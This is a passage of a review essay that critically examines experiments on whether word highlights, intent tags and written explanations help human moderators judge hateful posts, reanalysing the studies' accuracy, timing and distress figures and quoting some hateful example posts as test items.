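Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few hateful words without taking in the meaning of the tweet. If so, the comfort comes from reading less carefully, which is also how Carton and colleagues explain the additional misses in their experiment. A platform would want to know whether highlights can provide the comfort without the additional misses. In the tweet experiment, there was no sign that highlights improved accuracy compared with no explanation, but there was no reported reduction either.

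The accuracy figures in Nguyen and colleagues' study are inconsistent. They report that people were significantly more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals, with an effect size of 0.34 (the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations). But their printed averages of 0.476 and 0.465, with standard deviations of 0.104 and 0.109, imply an effect size of only 0.10, which would be far from significant with this number of people. The other effect sizes they give match their printed averages, so one of the accuracy figures is probably a misprint. Until someone corrects it, the claim that highlights beat counterfactuals on accuracy is not safe to use.

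Both averages are also below 0.50, the score participants would have got by accepting every flag. The low scores may be due as much to the tweets as to the participants' judgement. The researchers chose the flagged tweets the classifier was least confident about, and the correct answers came from two students who had labelled the dataset. Their definition of hate also included hostility towards an Asian country or organization, which some participants may have considered ordinary politics.

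The effects differed between Asian and other participants, mainly among those who saw counterfactuals. In that group, Asian participants' negative emotions rose by 4.11 points, compared with 1.74 for the others. Asian participants also finished faster, taking 257 seconds on average compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a company that wanted quick decisions would therefore have a reason to send anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would bear more of the distress.

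With highlights, there was no significant gap of this kind in distress. Highlights may have increased agreement with negative statements about China and South Korea more among non-Asian participants than among Asian participants, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.083). The measure is also debatable. One of its three statements says that the Chinese Communist Party spies on innocent Chinese people, which someone could believe out of sympathy for them. The score also counts increases in agreement but ignores decreases, so people who answer a little inconsistently appear to have become more prejudiced.

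The experiment allows at least 30 tests, because it has five outcomes, three pairs of conditions to compare, and a comparison of Asian and non-Asian participants within each condition. One or two of these tests would be expected to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Nguyen and colleagues report at least six that did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but it could explain any particular one. The lower distress with highlights is a promising result but needs repeating, because its p-value of 0.033 would not be significant after a strict correction for 30 tests.

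### Softening the words instead of marking them

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to protect moderators by changing the text they read. It can hide the target of a comment behind a grey box and replace offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, it turns a Korean comment that translates as "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women" into a complaint about an "embarrassing moment" caused by someone unnamed. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words.

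Eighty people, with an average age of 24, each moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site, half of them hateful. Even the control group saw the original text with the target in grey and offensive expressions underlined. Without a group that saw no highlights, the experiment can't measure their effect. The marks came from people's annotations, not from a classifier. The researchers also marked important words in the harmless comments so that the marks alone would not reveal which comments were hateful.

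| What participants saw | Accuracy | Share of hateful comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text with highlights | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18.1 |
| Offensive words softened | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25.2 |

The control group still kept 38 percent of the hateful comments, even though people had chosen which words to highlight. Half the comments were hateful, so the group's accuracy of 0.79 means that it deleted only about 4 percent of the harmless ones, and most of its mistakes were hateful comments it kept. One participant deleted 5 percent of the hateful comments and another deleted 98 percent, so marking the right words evidently does little to make people agree on which comments to delete.

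Park and colleagues describe the higher share of deletions in the last two groups as a slight improvement, though the differences between groups were not significant. But by the same calculation, people in the group with originals on request also deleted about 13 percent of harmless comments, compared with 4 percent in the control group. As with highlights on the Wikipedia comments, people seem to have moved their threshold, this time towards deleting more.

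In the interviews, one participant who could see the underlined expressions described focusing on them to decide whether the language was hateful. Participants who saw softened expressions were more likely to describe judging the comment as a whole, which may be why they took longer. Participants sometimes had to know the target to judge a comment. One said the comment about Korea's downfall would not be hate speech if the hidden word were "criminals".

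The system did little to reduce distress. Participants' mood worsened and their fatigue increased about as much as in the control group, possibly because they spent over 40 percent longer moderating each softened comment. They did rate hateful comments as less severe when the system had changed them, and 75 percent of those who saw softened expressions agreed that this protected their well-being.

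Participants' own reports differed from their mood scores, and this could happen in research on highlights too, because people can sincerely report that a tool helps them when it makes no measurable difference. The control group's mood also fell sharply, from 12.0 to about 2 on a scale from −24 to 24, even though every comment had highlights. Perhaps it would have fallen further without them, but the lower distress that Nguyen and colleagues found after 12 tweets may not last through 100 comments, let alone a full shift.

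### What these experiments could have detected

The designs differ so much that their results are hard to combine.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the highlights | Quality of the classifier | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 480 crowdworkers | Attention model | Right on 37.5% of the comments shown | Match with 54 raters |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | LIME | Right on 50% of the tweets shown | Accuracy, time and distress |
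| Geleta and colleagues | 40 volunteers | SHAP | Right on 68% (German) and 72% (English) in tests | Agreement with the suggestion |
| Lai and colleagues | 240 crowdworkers | Network that selects words | F1 of about 0.8 or 0.6 | Precision of the rules |
| Park and colleagues | 80 volunteers, mostly young adults | Human annotators | No classifier | Accuracy, time and distress |

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment with an attention model, and the experiments with LIME and SHAP provide weaker evidence. Graded colours, or marks for words that make a post seem less toxic, might have worked better than plain red. Carton and colleagues think a large difference is unlikely because their three kinds of highlight produced such similar results. That is a reasonable guess, but all three only marked words as toxic or left them plain, so neither alternative was tested.

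A high classifier error rate makes overreliance easier to measure but less typical of real moderation. In a real queue the classifier may be right most of the time, and people who have repeatedly seen it succeed have less reason to check it. Participants who expect it to be unreliable are probably more careful, so the experiments could underestimate how often moderators follow bad advice.

Testing highlights with a good classifier is much harder, though. If the classifier is right on 95 of 100 posts, someone who accepts every suggestion will be 95 percent accurate despite repeating all five mistakes. Highlights that help people catch one of those mistakes would be a real improvement, but they would raise accuracy by only one percentage point. Even Carton and colleagues' experiment would probably have failed to detect such a small gain. Researchers can address this by reporting accuracy on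 the classifier's mistakes separately, but they then need many participants or a sample with more mistakes than a real queue would contain.

An experiment's findings also depend on which classifier mistakes its sample includes. Every tweet in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment was flagged, so participants could correct false alarms but could not find abuse that the classifier had missed. The Wikipedia comments included both kinds of mistake, which made it possible to observe the tendency to trust unmarked text.

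Few participants had moderated anything. Eleven of the 80 people in the Korean experiment had managed an online community, and most of the other samples consisted mainly of crowdworkers or student volunteers. Experienced moderators might ignore highlights they don't need, or rely on them more under time pressure. Other experiments have studied professional moderators, or tested explanations, such as BiasX's, that state a post's implied meaning.

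None of the five experiments separated posts that require cultural knowledge from posts that don't, so they can't show whether a highlight helps an outsider notice an allusion. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by asking participants how long they had spent in Asia, how many Asian languages they spoke and where their families came from, but they used the answers to check whether similar people had similar experiences of the task. An easy next step would be to use their published data to compare accuracy with and without highlights at different levels of familiarity with Asia. This would still be an undemanding test of cultural knowledge, because the study used twelve English tweets about a virus that everyone had heard of, and most of them probably require little knowledge of Asia to understand.

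## Experiments with explanations that state intent, target or implied meaning

Highlighting words in "Immigrants are parasites" leaves the reader to work out what is wrong with them. Structured and free-text explanations include the reason. A structured explanation labels spans of the post with roles that a policy rule refers to. It would label "immigrants" as "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" as "dehumanizing comparison". A free-text explanation is a sentence about the post, such as "This implies that immigrants live off other people". Both kinds can express how "immigrants" and "parasites" are related, which attributions leave out, but they can also be wrong about the post even if they mention the right words.

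### Professional moderators and tagged spans

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested structured explanations on 25 experienced professional Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, stated in general terms that didn't refer to the post. In the third, they saw the post with tagged spans. The order of the settings and the posts shown in each varied between moderators. The moderators knew that the researchers were timing them.

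The tags came from human annotators because the best published model for producing them had an F1 of 53 percent. Calabrese and colleagues argue that they couldn't have measured the value of correct explanations with a model that was wrong half the time. They added errors to keep the task realistic. In each setting, 80 percent of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, and 10 percent were hateful but had a wrong one. The other 10 percent broke no rule but had an explanation that described a violation. In one hateful post with a wrong explanation, the writer says that Muslim countries are full of terrorists and also mentions having a trans boyfriend. The explanation tagged the boyfriend as the target.

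| | Policy rule | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, and the tagged spans cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. The standard error was 0.32 seconds, so the true reduction is probably between 0.7 and 2.0 seconds. Over 800 posts, or about four hours of work, this adds up to 18 minutes. Showing the policy rule saved no time, presumably because these moderators already knew the rules. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the tagged spans.

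All three moderators who became slower with tagged spans saw that setting first. Of the sixteen who saw it second or third, seven became faster and none slower. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that everyone needed time to get used to the posts, which about half the moderators said were unlike their usual work. Each setting came first about equally often, so this adjustment should hardly affect the average.

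Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. This is partly reassuring, because moderators might have become faster by trusting the tags and reading less. But the hateful posts with wrong explanations are a weak test of overreliance, because a moderator who believed that the trans boyfriend was the target would still have correctly removed the post. The posts that broke no rule are a better test, because a moderator who trusted their tags would have wrongly removed them. Accuracy didn't change significantly on these either, although there were only 80 of them in each setting.

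The experiment also had little room to show an improvement. A moderator who removed every post would have been right 90 percent of the time, and without explanations the moderators scored between 73 and 92 percent. Some of the decisions counted as errors may be cases where the professionals disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the dataset.

Calabrese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the available models could not produce explanations with 80 percent accuracy, and the moderators complained about errors even at that level. Models have since become much better at applying policy labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared language models with trained reviewers in two policy areas, using experts' decisions as the standard. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 F1 points of a single human review in one area and 0.6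 in the other. But these scores are for labels, and a model can label a post correctly while tagging the wrong person as its target.

It is also unclear which part of the structured explanation saved the time. The study did not test marking the same words without naming their roles, so the moderators may have benefited from the tags or just from seeing where to look.

### Intent tags on implicit hate

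In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to tag a set of training posts and trained a smaller model to do the same. Intent tags mark derogation, threats, comparisons and similar acts. Group tags mark any mention of a social group, from neutral names to slurs.

One hundred crowdworkers each judged about 63 posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts, and a post was kept only if at least four of them agreed about it. This probably made the answers more reliable, but it also removed posts on which experienced moderators disagree.

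| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.67 | 27.0 | |
| Intent tags | 0.79 | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 0.66 | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 0.68 | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 0.64 | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.71 | 31.8 | |
| Random confidence | 0.67 | 33.7 | |

According to the abstract, intent tags allowed people to outperform classifiers by 12.9 percent. That figure is relative; the difference was nine percentage points, with the classifier right on 70 percent of the posts and people with intent tags right on 79 percent. The more useful comparison is with people who saw only the post. They were right on 67 percent, so the tags added twelve points. If the judgments were spread evenly, each setting had about 900, and chance could not easily explain a twelve-point difference in a sample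 of that size.

The random tags looked like the real ones and slowed people down even more, but did not improve people's accuracy. So the gain in accuracy from intent tags didn't come from coloured words in general, or from spending longer on each post.

The improvement may, however, have come from the verdict that the tags imply. Someone who sees "derogation" attached to a phrase learns that a model considers the post hateful, and could do well just by agreeing. The tags do contain a good deal of information about the right answer. When Carvallo and colleagues inserted them into the text, a classifier's F1 on the same corpus rose from 73 to 79. Testing whether the stated reason matters would require comparing the tags with plain "hateful" or "not hateful" labels that were right equally often. The confidence display can't serve as that comparison, because it came from a classifier that was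 only 70 percent accurate. The paper also doesn't give separate results for posts with wrong tags, so readers can't tell how often a wrong tag misled people.

Tags made Snapchat's moderators faster but slowed these crowdworkers by six seconds. A professional can probably match a tag such as "dehumanizing comparison" to a familiar rule at once, while a crowdworker has to think about what it means. Implicit hate may also take longer than open hate to check against a tag.

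### Sentences about what a post implies

The Snapchat moderators said that when they felt unsure about a post, the reason was usually slang, unknown words or symbols, or missing cultural context. A tag such as "target" explains none of these. Calabrese and colleagues therefore suggest adding free text for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

An earlier experiment supports both expectations, at least when the explanations are good. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 social media posts and chose between four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it for everyone. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. In one example, the writer asks for "one of the boys" to carry something too heavy for the person addressed. The explanation is that the post targets women and implies they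 are physically weak. The explanation for a harmless post might be that it uses profanity without prejudice.

Some participants saw explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and others saw explanations by two of the researchers. A third group saw only the name of the target. These are the percentages of posts for which participants chose the right action:

| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
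|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 |
| Target only | 61.7 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| By GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 |
| By researchers | 66.5 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 |

On subtly toxic posts, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points and the machine's explanations by 2.4. But the machine's explanations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on harmless posts that looked toxic, and they made no difference to accuracy across all 30 posts. Any explanation, even one that only named the target in one or two words, raised the median time from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

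Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the explanations were correct. GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One it got wrong was "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". The joke is that people in Alabama marry their relatives, and to get it a reader has to know that eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry is for family trees. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 40 percent of the participants who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55 percent of those who saw no explanation and 60 percent of those who saw the correct one. A free-text explanation can therefore supply cultural knowledge that readers lack, but if the model lacks it too, the explanation can lead them to drop a correct suspicion.

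The researchers' explanations had advantages that a real tool would lack. The people who wrote them had also chosen the posts, so they knew the "right" answers. The explanations also revealed those answers, because only toxic posts had a target. Yet many participants didn't follow them. If one counts only whether participants treated a post as toxic or harmless, they were right about just 64 percent of the subtly toxic posts, although every explanation was correct. Some probably understood the implied stereotype but didn't think it was bad enough to act on.

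Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to which explanations worked. About 77 percent of those given machine explanations and 78 percent of those given the researchers' explanations agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly explained eight of the ten subtly toxic posts. Current models would probably do better. Rerunning the experiment with one would be cheap and show how much of the gap between 61.8 and 66.5 has closed.

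### Whether it helps to show the target

Showing the target alone barely changed accuracy in either experiment. Group tags raised it from 67 to 68 percent in one, and naming the target lowered it from 61.8 to 61.7 percent in the other. This is evidence against the idea that highlighting "Muslims" or "immigrants" helps a moderator by showing who is being attacked.

The likely reason is that moderators can usually see which group a post is about, and a group tag doesn't show whether the post attacks that group. Group tags even lowered a classifier's F1 on the Implicit Hate Corpus from 73 to 61, perhaps because the classifier came to treat any tagged group as a sign of hate.

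Both results are imperfect tests. Carvallo and colleagues tagged mentions of groups, but a group that is mentioned isn't always the target. The classifier was also right on 64 percent of posts in the group-tag setting, compared with 70 percent in the others, so the posts in that setting may have been harder. Zhang and colleagues named the actual target, but in many of their posts the target was already obvious.

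One post, "After you strip off his makeup and clothes, biologically he's still a man," attacks transgender people without mentioning them. Without an explanation, 40 percent of participants judged it correctly. Naming the target raised this to 55 percent, and adding what the post implies raised it slightly more, to between 58 and 60 percent. Naming the target didn't help with the Alabama joke, where the target is the first word. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the target is worth showing when the post leaves it out.

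The HateBuffer experiment described earlier fits this. Accuracy was slightly lower when the software hid the target, and Park and colleagues report that participants found the option to reveal it helpful. People need to know the target, so hiding it hurts, but pointing to a word they have already read adds little. Classifiers are most likely to get the target wrong in the posts where a target label would be most useful, as the Persian tweets showed.

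Explanations that name only the target may also be tiring to use. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 56 percent of participants who saw only the target found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent of those who saw full explanations. Perhaps this is because people who see only the target have to work out the reason themselves.

### How wrong explanations persuade

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested persuasion directly. They asked GPT-3 to explain why a tweet was hateful and then, separately, why the same tweet was not hateful. One of the two explanations was therefore always on the wrong side. They did this for 100 tweets from HateXplain, and 2,400 people in the United States took part in the ratings, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). These are the average ratings for the simplest type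 of explanation:

| Explanation | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Without explanations, people rated the hateful tweets 0.80 higher than the non-hateful ones. With wrong explanations, the non-hateful tweets averaged higher, at 3.64 compared with 3.57 for the hateful ones. One tweet suggests banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who read this explanation rated the tweet 4, compared with one of three without an explanation.

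The paper also reports that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets, but this is much weaker evidence than the shift in the averages. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three others who did not. The original annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets, so two groups of three would often disagree even without explanations. The study did not include a second group without explanations, which would have shown how often this happens.

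Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing both arguments, which left the averages almost unchanged, but this only shows that the two arguments cancelled out. People who saw both told hateful tweets from others about as well as people who saw neither (the gap between the averages was 0.83 with both and 0.80 with neither). The longer step-by-step versions caused fewer reversals, but each pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll to the end.

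Longer explanations may also be more persuasive. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news changed 20 percent of their decisions after reading detailed explanations from GPT and 8 percent after reading brief ones. Some of these changes were from right answers to wrong ones.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of two-sided explanations, though with users who report illegal posts rather than moderators. In a simulated social network, 450 people in Germany looked for illegal posts and chose the provision of German criminal law that each one broke. One group had an assistant that suggested a single provision and gave a short reason. Another group saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

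| Assistance | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

This design separates the format of the advice from its correctness. Both assistants favoured the same wrong provision, and the two-sided one gave it the stronger arguments. People who saw the alternatives were still far more likely to reject it. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, and people hardly needed help to reject a provision unrelated to the post.

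Which format is better depends on how often the advice is right. If $m$ is the share of right advice, and people behave as they did here, the accuracies are

$$\text{one suggestion} = 0.867m + 0.460(1-m), \qquad \text{both sides} = 0.820m + 0.740(1-m)$$

Showing both sides and giving a single suggestion are equally accurate when $m$ is about 0.86. If the advice is right 60 percent of the time, as GPT-3.5's explanations of subtly toxic posts were, showing both sides gives 79 percent accuracy and a single suggestion gives 70. If it is right 95 percent of the time, showing both sides gives 82 percent and a single suggestion gives 85. The calculation is rough, because people would probably come to trust an assistant that was nearly always right and then miss more of its mistakes.

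Participants also took longer with two-sided advice. When the advice was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 with a single suggestion. That may be acceptable for someone filing a legal report, but not for someone reviewing 800 posts. Sekwenz and colleagues also had annotators rate the reasons participants wrote for their reports, and neither assistant improved them. An explanation can evidently help people pick the right rule without helping them explain their choice any better.

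### Information that the reader lacks

A fluent explanation can be correct without helping a moderator. *SMARTER* (2025) includes a sample explanation that a Llama model generated for a post it labelled as implicit hate: the post "uses coded or indirect language to disparage a person or group" because of race. This is close to a definition of implicit hate. It doesn't identify the code or explain what it stands for, so it wouldn't help a moderator who didn't already understand the post. It resembles the generic policy text that most Snapchat moderators looked at only when in doubt.

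Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tried to give outsiders the cultural background they lack. In their system, GPT-4o searches the web and writes background notes on Korean comments, with instructions not to judge whether a comment is offensive. Two participants from Indonesia and Germany had earlier judged translated comments without such notes, and both marked "root out" as offensive in a comment about rooting out pro-Japanese collaborators. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who supported Japanese colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn. Korean annotators did not consider the comment offensive, so highlighting "root out" would only have encouraged the participants' mistake.

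Three non-Korean participants then judged 12 comments without the notes and again with them. Accuracy rose from 22 to 61 percent, or from about 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36. Participants could answer "I don't know", which counted as incorrect, so the notes may have helped partly by making them more willing to guess. Always answering "offensive" would have scored 58 percent, because seven of the 12 comments were offensive. The participants had also already seen every comment when they judged it with the notes. Still, this is the most direct test so far of whether an explanation can help outsiders with cultural subtext, and a larger version with separate groups for judging with and without notes would be well worth running.

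Leaving out the verdict doesn't guarantee that an explanation is neutral. When Wang, Hee and colleagues asked GPT-3 only for the context of a tweet, the average rating of non-hateful tweets fell from 3.16 to 2.82. Many of these explanations merely summarized the tweet.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, give a mathematical definition of useful additional information. Suppose a moderator already has a recommendation $Z$, such as another person's verdict, and a tool adds a set of hints $S$. If the aim is accuracy, the value of the hints is

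$$V = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_d P(y=d \mid S, Z)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_d P(y=d \mid Z)\Bigr]$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $d$ is the decision. Each term is the accuracy of someone who makes the best possible use of the information. A hint that only repeats what the recommendation already implies has a value of zero, even if it is a perfectly faithful account of how the recommendation came about. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to write hints with a high value.

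They then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their plan for the analysis beforehand. In it, 232 people judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. They always saw a verdict from one group of annotators, Asian millennial women with a college degree, and the right answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. The help they received varied:

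| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Hints from ComplLLM | 60.9% |
| Features from HypotheSAEs, a method that ignores the existing verdict | 48.0% |
| Another model's prediction, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% |

The prediction in the last row contained the most information about the right answer, but people did no better with it than without it. Giving people a reason can therefore do more than tell them the prediction, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the intent tags worked the same way.

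The low accuracy is odd, though, because the annotators' verdict was right on 85 percent of the test data. Anyone who repeated it should have scored far above 50 percent on typical conversations. Perhaps the verdict was wrong on many of the 28 conversations, or people distrusted it. In either case, an assistant that is good at correcting other people's verdicts would look unusually helpful. The benefit also varied a lot between participants. Judging a chatbot's replies is also different from judging what people write to one another.

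The ComplLLM hints also differed from the others in several ways. Each named a pattern (such as "promotes violence") and included a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. The experiment did not test these parts separately, so some of the eleven-point gain could have come from the excerpt or the explanation rather than from choosing hints that complement the existing verdict, which is the feature Guo and colleagues emphasize.

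### Content, format, correctness and the missing comparison

Several of these experiments isolate one factor reasonably well. Real and random intent tags have the same format, so their thirteen-point difference must come from the content. The two assistants for reporting illegal posts favoured the same wrong provision, so the difference in how often people rejected it must come from how the advice was presented. The explanations by GPT-3.5 and by the researchers had the same format and differed mainly in quality. Content, format and correctness therefore all seem to matter. A good format can limit the harm from a wrong explanation but can't add knowledge its author lacked.

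The helpful explanations all described the post, not how an abuse classifier had reached its decision. Human annotators wrote the tags for Snapchat's moderators, and a separate model produced the intent tags. The sentences about implied bias came from researchers or from a language model given the post. Such explanations may be enough for a moderator, but not for a developer who wants to know why the classifier keeps flagging harmless posts.

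These results don't show that structured or free-text explanations are better than word attributions, because no experiment on abusive posts has yet compared them directly with SHAP or LIME highlights and measured people's accuracy. The twelve-point gain from intent tags isn't directly comparable with Carton and colleagues' null result, because the posts, the people and the definition of a right answer were all different. Nguyen and colleagues compared LIME highlights with rewritten tweets, but the rewrites didn't state what the original tweets meant.

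A good comparison would use the same posts and the same verdicts throughout, including enough wrong verdicts to measure overreliance. Different groups would see:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with SHAP or LIME highlights
- the verdict with the words that annotators marked, in plain colour
- the same words with tags for target and intent
- the verdict with a sentence about what the post implies

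Comparing the second and third groups would show whether it matters which words a tool marks, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether naming those words' roles adds anything. Comparing the first and last would show whether a reason helps beyond its verdict. If half of the participants knew the community that the posts came from, the experiment would also test the claim about cultural context.

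The closest existing study is about fake product reviews. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to rate word highlights and explanations written by a language model. People rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether people became better at recognizing fake reviews. The ratings for understandability and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99, so the separate ratings may reflect one general impression. Persuasiveness is a doubtful advantage, given how persuasive explanations affected the ratings of hateful tweets.

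Naveed and colleagues also warn against applying their result to every task. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so highlighting words in a review is of little help to people, whereas hate speech often contains words that make it easy to recognize. Highlights might therefore work better on openly abusive posts than they did on reviews, but probably not on posts like the Alabama joke, in which no word is offensive by itself.

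## What moderators ask for and what deployed systems provide

Designers of moderation tools have mostly asked people whether they like an explanation, which is easier to find out than whether it improves their decisions. Bunde (2021), in *AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators*, observes that people and classifiers often disagree because the classifiers lack cultural and social knowledge. Bunde's remedy is a dashboard that shows why a neural network predicted hate. People rated the dashboard as more useful, easier to use and more trustworthy when it included explanations, but these ratings do not show whether people supplied the knowledge that the classifier lacked.

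### What people with moderating experience wanted

Meske and Bunde (2022), in *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, developed such a tool in three rounds. They began by interviewing 11 people who had moderated on social media for six months to six and a half years. The interviewees came from a university environment or were recommended by other interviewees, so they were not a representative sample of moderators. The interviewees looked at mock-ups with highlighted words, a bar chart of word weights, a "confidence barometer" and several charts about the person who wrote the post.

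One interviewee found the bar chart unnecessary for making a decision, and another thought the highlight colours would be annoying over a long session. The designers understandably removed the chart and kept the highlights, but the chart was the only part of the display that showed how much weight each word carried.

The interviewees also asked for things that word scores can't provide. They wanted to know what action moderators had already taken against the user and to have a way to contact the user informally. Both are useful for choosing a penalty, which depends on more than the words. In the dashboard experiment by Geleta and colleagues, the correlation between the severity participants saw in a post and the penalty they chose was moderate in English (0.54) but weak in German (0.19).

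A user's history can mislead moderators, though. The tool included charts of how much hate speech the user had posted before. If such charts count the classifier's own flags, someone whose dialect the classifier often mistakes for hate speech will look like a repeat offender.

In the second round, 190 people with moderating experience gave the revised tool an average of about 4 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use. As everyone saw the same version, these ratings don't show what the highlights contributed. The third round did include a comparison. Of 360 people, half saw the tool with highlighted words and half saw it without them. The published test statistics imply the following probabilities, counting ties as half:

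| Rating | Chance that a random person with highlights gave a better rating than a random person without |
|---|---|
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 83% |
| Informativeness | 72% |
| Trustworthiness | 71% |
| Understanding of how the tool works | 62% |

These differences are large, so it makes sense that designers like highlights, but Meske and Bunde didn't measure whether people judged the posts correctly or faster. The highlights also raised trust more than they raised understanding, although the classifier had misclassified 107 of 790 test posts. Carton and colleagues found that highlights left accuracy about the same, so people may well find a task easier without doing it any better. The preference of Snapchat's moderators for tagged spans is more informative because Calabrese and colleagues also timed the moderators.

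### Researchers who read generated explanations

People can also expect too much of explanations before they have seen any. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained its classifications in writing, then asked them again after they had spent up to an hour rating explanations of abusive posts. More than half had expected written explanations to be "highly useful", but the most common answer afterwards was "moderately unuseful".

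According to the paper, the ratings fell by 48 percent for usefulness and 64 percent for trustworthiness. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the distribution of answers on a scale that starts at 1, but the ratings clearly fell. The explanations came from small, older models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so current models would probably disappoint people less.

The participants also rejected 39 percent of the reference explanations, which were supposed to be correct. For posts from HateXplain, a reference explanation was a sentence listing the hateful words that annotators had marked. For the other posts, it stated what the post implied. Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't give separate rejection rates for the two kinds, so we can't tell which one people preferred.

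Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that matched human reasoning, and three wanted ones that matched the model's. The paper links the majority's preference to the need for background knowledge about slang and slurs. That preference makes sense for someone trying to understand a post, but a developer who follows it could easily produce an explanation that interprets the post correctly and misstates the model's reasoning, like the fluent Urdu explanations described earlier.

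### Moderators working outside English

Many professional moderators have more basic problems. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organization, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It interviewed moderators, users, company representatives and others.

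Moderators described having to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift with the permitted one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item. The intent tags that improved crowdworkers' accuracy also slowed them by about six seconds per post, which would add more than an hour and a half over 1,000 posts. Most people would need more than 36 seconds to read a 173-word pair of arguments like those GPT-3 generated. Unless employers lowered these quotas, moderators could use a detailed explanation only for a few difficult posts.

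Speaking the language doesn't guarantee that a moderator understands the post. Tunisian moderators could receive posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well, and mostly Kenyan teams handled Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. In the Tamil case, moderators had to judge posts that software had translated into English, and no one told them the original language. Highlights would be especially hard to use on such translations. If a moderator saw the English words "feels the chilli" in red and didn't know the comment was originally in Hindi, they wouldn't know where to look up the idiom.

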